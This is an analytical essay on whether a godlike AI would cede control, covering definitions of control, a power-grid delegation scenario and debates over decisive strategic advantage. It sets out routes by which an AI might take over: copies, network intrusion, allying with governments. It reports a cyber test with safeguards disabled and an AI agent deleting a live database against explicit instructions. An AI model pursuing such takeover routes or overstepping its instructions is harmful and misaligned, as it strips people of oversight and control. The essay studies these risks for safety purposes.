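# Whether a godlike intelligence would cede control of the planet

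## Where the question comes from and what it asks

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has built one, but people have argued since the early days of computing about what would happen to human authority if somebody did. Most of that argument is about whether such machines would take over. A related question is whether a superintelligence that could run the planet would leave people in charge, give power back to them, pass it to someone else, or keep it. The answer depends on what the superintelligence wants, how people made it, and what they could still do to stop it.

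### From Turing to the gorillas

People worried about intelligent machines before computers existed. In *Erewhon* (1872), a novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, a society bans intelligent machines. Butler pictured machines as parasites that benefit from people's unwitting help in their evolution, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of such ideas. The most prominent theme in the writings it covers is the fear that machines would displace humans as the dominant intelligent species, though some authors hoped for an alliance instead.

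Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, brought Butler's idea to the radio in two BBC talks in 1951. In the earlier talk, he said people might keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would come within the next thousand years. In the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he no longer offered the reassurance about turning off the power. He argued that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another, and would soon surpass human thinkers. He concluded that people should sooner or later "expect the machines to take control".

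It is unclear how Turing meant this. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads it as satire with a serious purpose, in which Turing mocked intellectuals who would give up independent thought to protect their position. On this reading, he also hoped that machines taught by individuals, rather than companies or states, would spread power more widely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes the line as a straightforward prediction. Either way, Turing did not explain why a better thinker would want control or discuss what it would do with it.

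I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, gave the best-known account of how machines might get so far ahead. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That would happen only if each improvement left the next one within reach, and people still dispute whether it would. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

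Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage often leave that proviso out. It matters a good deal here because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than work out a method on their own. They would have to trust what it told them, so on this view human control is already something the stronger party grants.

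Good had earlier proposed a different safeguard. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that whether the explosion led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings". This aim differs from docility, since a machine might serve people well without obeying them, or obey them without caring about their welfare. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, makes roughly this distinction between the alignment problem and the control problem, and says that people often confuse the two.

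Good later lost his optimism. The 1965 paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". His stated reason was that international competition would keep anyone from preventing a takeover by machines.

The comparison with gorillas entered the debate in the 2010s. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) draws the parallel with humans and machines. A summary of the book on a University of York page adds its one consolation, that people get to make the first move. Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019), and a Cato Institute review quotes his definition of it as whether humans can keep "their supremacy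 and autonomy" among machines much more intelligent than they are. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that people will build systems more intelligent than themselves, so they face the task of retaining power, forever, over entities more powerful than they are. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

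In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee version of this comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on them. Human dominance may also owe as much to culture and technology as to individual brains, since a lone, untaught human would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape much of how they build AI. This last point seems right, and it makes the problem one of engineering rather than biology. The comparison also shows only that the weaker species depends on the stronger one. A stronger species may use its position in very different ways, and the comparison doesn't settle which to expect, which is the main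 question here.

### Agents, goals and alignment

Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts. This includes people, companies and even thermostats, so it is too broad for questions about control. Carlsmith uses a narrower definition that excludes thermostats. His agents use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A person who wants to be in New York does this when they buy a ticket, check the departure time and get up early to pack. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, also counts, though its model of the world covers only the board. In everyday use in 2026, an "AI agent" is a system that takes a task from a person and works through the steps itself, often with software tools.

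A system has a goal, in this sense, if it chooses actions for the outcomes they are likely to bring about. It does not need feelings or consciousness. The goal can also be temporary, since a system may plan hard to complete one task and have no aim once the task is over. Such a system would have much less reason to keep control of a planet than one with plans for the next thousand years.

The standard mathematical picture of goal-directed choice is expected-utility maximisation. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, which stands for how much it prefers that outcome. For each action it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

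EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Imagine a delivery program that scores 10 for a parcel on time and 0 for a late one. The motorway offers a 70% chance of arriving on time, so it is worth 7. The back roads offer a 90% chance but use extra fuel, which deducts 1 point, so they are worth 9 − 1 = 8. The program therefore takes the back roads, even if they pass a school at closing time, unless someone has included the risk to the children in its scoring.

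John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described in this way. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Their result places no limit on what the agent prefers, so a perfectly consistent agent may want something pointless or dreadful. Real systems may not be perfectly consistent. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on perfect consistency. It requires only that a system's behaviour be close enough to planning that we can predict what it will do by attributing plans and goals to it.

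The school in the example is a small case of misalignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what people want, and it depends on which people we mean. A system might match its maker's wishes but work against its users, or serve its users at the expense of everyone else. Russell thinks misalignment is how Turing's prediction would come true. People would give machines fixed objectives and specify them badly, so the machines would need no will of their own. He compares this to getting three wishes from a genie, where the last wish is always to undo the first two.

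### What "godlike" adds

The definition of superintelligence requires a large margin over humans in nearly every area. Russell doubts that anyone could point to the moment when AI passes human intelligence, because abilities do not lie on one scale. For example, a chess program plans very well, while a search engine cannot plan at all. Still, there are physical reasons to think that minds much better than ours are possible. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and computer chips run about ten million times faster. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull, and people can copy software.

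As of December 2026, AI can already do some things that until recently took leading experts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before release, these two versions of one system solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes trials on a simulated company network in which staff had planted no weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's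 safeguards, no security team was on watch, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These results are extraordinary, but they are in particular domains, and a superintelligence would need a comparable lead in almost every domain.

"Godlike" refers to the far end of the range, where the gap is so wide that people could neither follow the being's plans nor counter them. Such a being need not know everything or be able to do everything. Max Tegmark's story *The Last Invention of Man* (Nautilus, 2017) illustrates this. Its machine, Prometheus, builds a business empire for its owners within months but is still "far from omniscient". It has to watch a few hundred films before it can judge how audiences will react to one. Its designs for better computer hardware take up to two years to produce results, because human engineers have to learn the techniques and do the building. The story is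 fiction, but a real godlike intelligence would also have to get its facts from somewhere and would need time to move matter.

The third mistaken idea is that such a being must be good. Russell traces the concept of intelligence used in AI back to Aristotle, for whom "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". Skill in choosing means can serve any end. Some philosophers think a sufficiently wise mind would also come to care about the right things, and they may be right, but they need a separate argument for it.

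Picturing a god can also make other futures hard to take seriously. In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), written for the research group AI Impacts, Michael Wulfsohn describes his own preoccupation with a scenario in which a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly and wields complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability well below one half if asked, but he kept drifting back to it. Alternatives, such as people directly controlling their invention or slow progress beyond human level, felt unreal to him. He worried that a field full of people in the same state could make poor decisions and put off the public, though he had no evidence that it had decided badly, and he credited the scenario with drawing people, himself included, to the subject. One man's account can't establish how common this habit is. But his warning applies with some force to any question about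 a godlike being ceding control, since the wording already implies a single being, total power and a moment of choice. Control might instead pass to many systems over many years, without any such moment.

### Three questions that get run together

Discussions of AI and power easily move between three questions: whether a godlike intelligence could take control, whether it would leave control with people or return it, and whether people should offer it control. Each question requires different evidence. Whether a system could take control depends on technology, economics and the resistance it would meet, and in particular on whether one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals together. Whether it would cede control depends on its goals and design. Whether people should offer it control is a question of values and legitimacy, which the machine's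 capability cannot settle.

These questions can have different answers. Engineers might build a machine that could seize the planet but would never try. Another machine might be willing to defer and still end up running everything because people kept handing it decisions. A system's good behaviour while people can switch it off is only weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems taking power from humanity, and he says he does not assume that humans should always keep it. For a long time, few people pursued the question of whether they should. By late 2026 it had become a separate dispute between those who would deliberately hand control to AI and those who think this would be a grave mistake.

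## What control is and what ceding it would mean

An AI can cede control only if it has some, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what people would be losing. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Luck doesn't count, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning. Results that would have happened anyway don't count either, so people do not control the sunrise, even though they want it to happen.

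Russell's idea of power covers only achieving objectives, but control also requires setting them. Someone who always got what they wanted would not be in control if another party decided what they wanted. A very persuasive superintelligence could put people in that position while granting their every request.

### What control requires

Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control, including the ability to set goals and change them later. A job applicant who keeps failing may apply elsewhere or retire early. Societies need the same freedom. If an AI pursued the goals people had in 2026 and nobody could revise them, later generations would have lost control, even though the AI was doing what its makers had asked.

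Achieving a goal takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off, then measures again. Chin and colleagues find the same loop in humanity's response to ozone depletion, in which scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the ban took effect. The loop fails if any step fails, so even a perfect thermometer can't keep a house warm when the boiler is broken.

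The loop also needs enough different responses. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in 1956. In its simplest form, it applies where any one response would leave different disturbances with different results. Then:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A regulator with 4 possible responses to 12 kinds of disturbance cannot get the number of outcomes below 3. To hold the outcome steady, it would need 12 responses. Speed also matters, since a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however powerful the heater. Willingness matters too. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do, and a strong heater set never to run at full power may still fail to keep a house warm in a blizzard.

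Under Ashby's law, a controller needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. For people trying to control a superintelligence, the disturbances would be its possible moves, and it would have many more of these than people have responses. Reacting to it would therefore not be enough, and people would have to limit its moves beforehand or depend on its goals.

The remaining requirement is that the parts of a system must work toward roughly the same goal. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to deliver the parcels, but it doesn't matter if a driver also wants to learn the guitar at weekends. Enforcing this alignment can make the parts less able to adapt, because a driver with a rule for every turn cannot find a way round a closed road. The company therefore controls its deliveries better by leaving the driving to the drivers. Delegation is an ordinary part of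 being in control, so delegating to an AI is not in itself a loss of control.

### Whose control, and over what

A haulage company decides which towns its lorries visit, and the driver decides when to change lanes. They have control at different levels, and either could lose it while the other kept it. Chin and colleagues conclude that "are humans in control?" can't be answered without specifying which humans and at what level. If an AI obeyed one government perfectly, that government might have more control than any in history, while everybody else might have almost none.

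Humanity as a whole has no central authority, though bodies such as the United Nations sometimes act on its behalf. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. A superintelligence that wanted to return control "to humanity" would therefore have to choose whom to give it to, and in making that choice it would still be exercising control.

People can also keep control of an AI system and still lose control of what they care about. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Each system may be doing what its user asked, but the court can no longer establish the facts. No machine has gained the control the court lost, so no machine could give it back. Conversely, people might be unable to direct an AI and still run their own farms, schools and parliaments, if it left these alone.

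People disagree about how much direction humans need to keep. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) sets out four types of control described by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense. Under intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Yampolskiy thinks that literal obedience is unsafe, but that full delegation amounts to losing control.

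*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes nearly the opposite view of delegation. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to an aligned AI could increase their effective control, and refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. Chin and colleagues' definition helps locate the disagreement. An aligned AI could clearly make people better at achieving their goals, but whether people would still be setting those goals depends on what happens when they change their minds and the AI thinks they are wrong.

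### Losing control

Official definitions are mostly about control of AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible. An AI that served a dictator would fall outside this definition, because someone would control it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) emphasizes the difference between very costly and impossible recovery, since emergency planners can do something about the former. It adds that an irreversible loss need not lead to extinction or catastrophe, though people would have to live with the result indefinitely.

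The report concentrates on active scenarios, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. It separately treats passive scenarios, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both and describes the passive kind, in which humanity does the ceding, as "passively ceding control".

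The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a lower bar, under which control is lost when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of definition matters. A coding system recently wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That would count as loss of control under the European wording, but not under the Safety Report's 2025 wording, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

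Stix and colleagues therefore prefer to describe degrees of loss, judged by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call minor, easily contained events "deviations". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great effort or expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first real bounded cases came in 2026 and involved all the leading AI companies.

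Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used that estimate to score both severity and persistence, which is a weakness because a scenario that scores high on one must then score high on the other. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. A benevolent machine that looked after everyone and never gave power back would be low in severity and very high in persistence, but their graph includes no such scenario.

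In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales offers better terms for such a case. He distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the capacity to do things oneself. Power over people need not disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, directs the players' training with their consent and for their good. Bales calls illegitimate power over people domination. People are incapacitated when they lose the power to build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and friendship, and disenfranchised when they no longer influence the shape of civilisation. The benevolent machine would disenfranchise people without incapacitating them. Whether it would also dominate them depends on what makes power legitimate, which Bales mostly leaves open.

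Bales points out that, on one influential view, domination requires only the ability to control others, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, a superintelligence that wanted to leave people in charge would still dominate them if it could take over at any time. He suggests a partial solution, in which AI systems build institutions that limit their own power over humans.

### Five ways to cede

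Ceding control means leaving, returning, sharing or transferring the final say when one could keep it. A machine that obeys because people would otherwise switch it off is not ceding anything. One that could keep the final say might give it up in several ways:

- It never takes power. People go on governing, and the AI advises them or stays out of the way.
- It accepts a veto. It runs things, but stops when people object. This calls for corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction or shutdown.
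- It returns power after holding it, for instance once an emergency is over.
- It divides power, keeping some decisions and leaving the rest to people or to other AI systems.
- It transfers power to a third party, such as one company, one state or a successor AI.

Transferring control, returning it and never taking it would leave people in very different positions. If the AI transferred control to another party, it would have ceded control, but most people might be no better off. Returning control may also be harder than never taking it, because people could have lost the skills and institutions they need to govern.

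The clearest human case of returning power is a trustee who manages a fortune for a child and hands it over when the child reaches, say, 25. From then on the heir may waste every penny. This suggests a rough test. The stronger party has ceded control if the weaker one can make a decision that the stronger one dislikes and the decision stands. If the trustee could hold on to the money until the heir seemed wise enough, the trustee would still have the final say. Unlike a human trustee, a godlike intelligence would not answer to any court.

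The British monarch can legally refuse assent to any bill, but none has done so since 1708. The crown has lost the final say in practice, although it gave up much of its power under duress. In a world run by AI, people might likewise hold a veto without having the final say. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how Chinese emperors kept the right to decide while power moved to whoever filtered their information. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers, came to choose which reports reached the emperor first, and so settled which problems he treated as urgent. A veto over a superintelligence would give people little control if they knew only what it told them.

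When a pilot takes over from an autopilot, the autopilot cedes no control, because it never had the final say. This is a good model of delegation that people can revoke, as long as the pilot can still fly. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, calls control robust when it holds across a wide range of circumstances. A pilot who has forgotten how to land in fog lacks robust control, because they can rely on their own flying only in good weather.

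A well-kept pet has food, warmth and medical care, and its owner may let it choose the route of the walk. The owner is still in control, because they can overrule the pet at any moment. A superintelligence could likewise treat people very well without ceding any control to them.

The pet also raises the question of whether anyone should want control over another mind. Nyholm doubts that such control is always good. People admire self-control, often for its own sake, but they regard controlling another adult as wrong in itself. If an AI is best understood as an extension of its user's agency, controlling it is a kind of self-control, and Nyholm has no objection. If it were a person, people would face what he calls a control dilemma, since giving up control could be dangerous and keeping it could be wrong. He is sceptical that robots will ever be persons, and worries more about what it would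 symbolise to dominate something built to look like a person. His argument has limits, since he accepts that control over a child can be good, and societies restrain dangerous adults without treating them as property. Still, if a superintelligence were a person, human control over it would need a justification beyond the fact that people built it.

### An AI that runs the power grid

Imagine a country that brings AI into its electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from second to second. At first the AI only forecasts tomorrow's demand, and engineers decide which power stations to run. If the AI fails, they go back to their own forecasts the same afternoon.

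The forecasts are good, so the operator lets the AI draft instructions to the power stations, with an engineer approving each one. Bills fall. Soon the engineers have hundreds of drafts to review each shift, and they start approving them with little scrutiny. Niu explains that this is rational because approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it. The operator then brings in a second AI to check the first. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar sequence inside AI companies, which delegate first the work, then the review and finally the decisions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

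Over the next few years the operator connects millions of car chargers and home batteries, which the AI adjusts every second. The old reserve power stations now look wasteful, so the operator closes them with the regulator's permission. It also closes the manual control room, and the staff there retire. The law still allows the energy minister to switch off the AI at any time.

Whether the minister can really do so depends on how long people would need to get the grid running without the AI, and how long the country could bear to be without reliable power. Delegation is revocable as long as the first time is shorter than the second. Suppose the country can bear three days. Recovery takes an afternoon at first, but eventually it takes two years, because somebody has to build reserve stations and train engineers. The delegation stops being revocable when recovery first takes longer than three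 days, perhaps on the day the last experienced shift retires, even though nobody has broken a rule and the AI has never asked for more power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the resulting position, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The minister still sets the goals, and the AI may be perfectly aligned with them. But the minister has lost the variety of responses and can now only leave the AI running or black out the country. Stix and colleagues cite evidence that a blackout does more harm the longer it lasts. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear a similar loss of human influence across the economy, culture and the state.

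This outcome is avoidable. Chin and colleagues recommend promoting AI systems slowly, as one would a new employee, and keeping a fallback in case they have to be demoted. Their example is Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant reportedly did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service got worse in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people, which it could do because there were still people to hire. A grid operator could likewise keep some reserve stations open and regularly practise running the system by hand. Both would cost money every year, and in most years they would seem unnecessary.

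If the operator has not done this, the AI holds a power that it never seized and could not return just by stopping. Switching itself off out of respect for human authority would cut off electricity to every hospital. To cede control, it would have to keep the grid running for two more years while it helped people learn to run it without the AI.

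## Whether one system could gain decisive control

The AI in the power-grid example gained its power because people kept giving it work. Writers on superintelligence have paid more attention to another possibility, in which one system gets so far ahead that even an alliance of all its rivals could not stop it. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Its holder could use it to create a singleton, a world order that has a single decision-maker at the top and that no rival can overturn.

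The decision-maker could be a state or a company instead of a machine. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, also counts the leaders of a joint international AI project, if a treaty lets them punish any country that breaks away.

Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. pimpale combines the two, arguing that a weapon nobody would ever use gives no real advantage. That makes sense for military planning, but it would mean that a being that could dominate everyone and chose not to has no advantage.

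The closest historical parallel is the early Cold War, when the United States had atomic weapons it could deliver and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior American officers wanted to attack before the Soviets caught up. President Eisenhower refused, and pimpale quotes his reason: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The advantage may not have been decisive, since the Americans had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was already in the middle of Europe. But Eisenhower held back because winning would have been horrible, and a superintelligence that could win without mass killing would not have that reason.

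### The argument for dominance

The usual argument is that a superintelligence would plan and do research better than any person and, because it is software, could run as many fast copies of itself. The copies' work would bring wealth, new weapons, influence over people and access to other computers before any rival could respond. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the argument fails if any step is wrong.

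Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would do as much thinking in a year as a million researchers. Their cautious estimate is a tenfold speed-up in AI development, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. That is far below a millionfold speed-up, so it leaves a lot of room for time spent waiting on experiments and computers.

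They also distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly", in which a state would not have to fear even those weapons, would be a decisive strategic advantage.

A superintelligence would need only one route to decisive control to succeed. If there were four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Obstacles shared between the routes would lower that figure. A shortage of factories would delay both new weapons and new industries, and a capable rival might block every route at once.

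*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a common belief that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage over its rivals can only grow. Suppose two projects both double their capability every three months, and one is three months ahead. The absolute gap between them keeps growing, but the leader is always exactly twice as capable. Its relative advantage grows only if being ahead makes it improve faster. Its better AI systems might well find improvements faster, but discoveries may also get harder to make, and rivals may steal them.

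pimpale expects present methods to take months or years to get from human level to strong superintelligence, so several projects might rise together. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar view. They think a first developer would gain a decisive military advantage only if its capability jumped very quickly and it could also overcome nuclear deterrence. If the gains were gradual, other states would keep up or step in.

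### From intelligence to power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that he thinks people confuse intelligence with power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and physicists don't run the world. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate.

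This is a good objection to the idea of a lone genius taking control, but it is weaker against a large number of copies. Patel himself says that intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. A reader replying to Patel points out that thousands of nearly identical copies could work together without first having to win authority over one another. If they did cooperate, their position would be closer to Britain's than to Trevithick's. Patel predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which could also leave people with little power.

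Copies of a system would still need things that thinking alone can't supply. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that the difficulty of building real objects and getting through institutions holds back economic growth. Critics whom pimpale summarises likewise say that a new weapon may need large amounts of energy and slow physical tests, then fail in its first battle or fit badly with everything else an army uses.

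An AI without hands could hire people, persuade them or use robots, so lacking a body would slow it down more than stop it. The need for materials and time would be harder to overcome. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than human scientists do, by choosing them better and learning more from each, but it would still have to run those whose results it could not calculate. If one of these took a year, people and rivals could act in the meantime.

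Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to decisive control. To dominate a nuclear state, an attacker would have to stop it from hitting back, and a single surviving submarine might make the attack a disaster. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are unconvinced. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

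The gorilla reply is a fair warning against confidence, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence could disarm the nuclear states. Physics limits a superintelligence too, and some defences may depend on physical limits rather than on outsmarting the attacker. An AI might also avoid the problem by making itself useful to every nuclear state, so that it would not need to disarm any of them.

### Unpredictable systems

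People often imagine that a godlike intelligence could foresee everything. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, use chaos theory to show why it could not. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the starting error is e₀ and it doubles every d days, then after t days it is:

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the error in a prediction doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty. Quantum effects eventually limit how small the error can be. Weather simulations, for example, do worse after about ten days than a guess from past records for the same place.

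Heninger and Johnson show that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, though they admit that nobody has settled how far chaos affects the whole brain. If they are right, even a superintelligence would find it hard to manipulate a person precisely over a long period.

Several readers of the post replied that power depends more on steering than on prediction. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. People can't forecast next month's weather either, but they can build roofs to keep out the rain. This seems right, but chaos would still prevent a superintelligence from setting a plan in motion and leaving it to unfold over years. It would have to keep watching and correcting, so it would need sensors, communications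 and ways to act all over the world, and people could interfere with those.

Another reader adds that defenders can make themselves hard to predict. If guards choose patrol routes by rolling dice, an attacker can't predict tomorrow's route, however intelligent it is, unless it can tamper with the dice. It can still work out the possible routes and prepare for all of them. Randomness helps weak defenders most when they can also react quickly.

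### When small forces beat empires

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to other countries as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532.

These cases are more worrying because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so a much smaller advantage than superintelligence was enough. But they also had advantages besides skill. Cortés had steel, horses, cannon, and tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. Smallpox had already killed much of the capital's population, including an emperor, before the final siege. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war, and the Incas still held out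 in the mountains until 1572. Both men could get ships and reinforcements from an empire across the ocean.

An AI would have to find substitutes for all this. Local allies may be the easiest to replace. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, imagines an AI offering itself to governments with little to lose and promising to help them dominate the world. Each government might think it was using the AI, much as Cortés's allies thought they were using him. Those allies defeated the Aztecs but ended up under Spanish rule.

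Spain kept building ships and guns whatever happened to the conquistadors in Mexico. An AI would find it harder to secure such a source of supplies. If it turned against people early on, it would be fighting the society that provided its chips and electricity, so it would need to keep that society running or already have its own supply.

### The test on a simulated company network

The route with the best evidence so far is through computer systems. The British test described earlier used a network called Zero Energy, which the AI Security Institute spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the network to take much longer to breach.

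| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The change was fast. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network only in April. On the harder network, the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, as Constantin describes. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier tests. Because it involves research as well as attack, it supports more than one step of the argument for dominance.

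If real networks were like this one, a thousand break-ins at the median price would cost about $168,000, and no human team could attack that many targets at once for so little money.

But having the safeguards off, no defenders and a head start made the job easier. A real security team might have noticed the intruder within those 15 hours and cut it off. The security company Irregular tested the older of the two successful models in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different targets, but they show that "hardened" covers a wide range of defenses.

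The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's top cyber rating, "Critical", for both models. A model can reach that rating by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. This is a serious danger, but it is far from control of a planet. Breaking into a company's network does not let an intruder run the company for years against its owners' wishes, because the owners can disconnect machines and restore backups. Governments and companies can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses first.

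The models were also doing what the testers had asked, so the result is evidence of their ability and gives no reason to think they seek power. But it weakens the common reassurance that secure networks would keep AI from seizing control.

### Races and sabotage

The belief that a decisive advantage is possible can affect what states do even if nobody has proved it, because being second looks intolerable to leaders who hold it. Katzke and Futerman accept that belief for the sake of argument, and reason that an American project that promised dominance over China and Russia would give both a reason to attack it before it succeeded. An attack would be more tempting if their spies couldn't steal the project's results, since stealing them would let both countries keep up and remove the American advantage.

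Many people see such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

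Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, which is true when p is above 1/9. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

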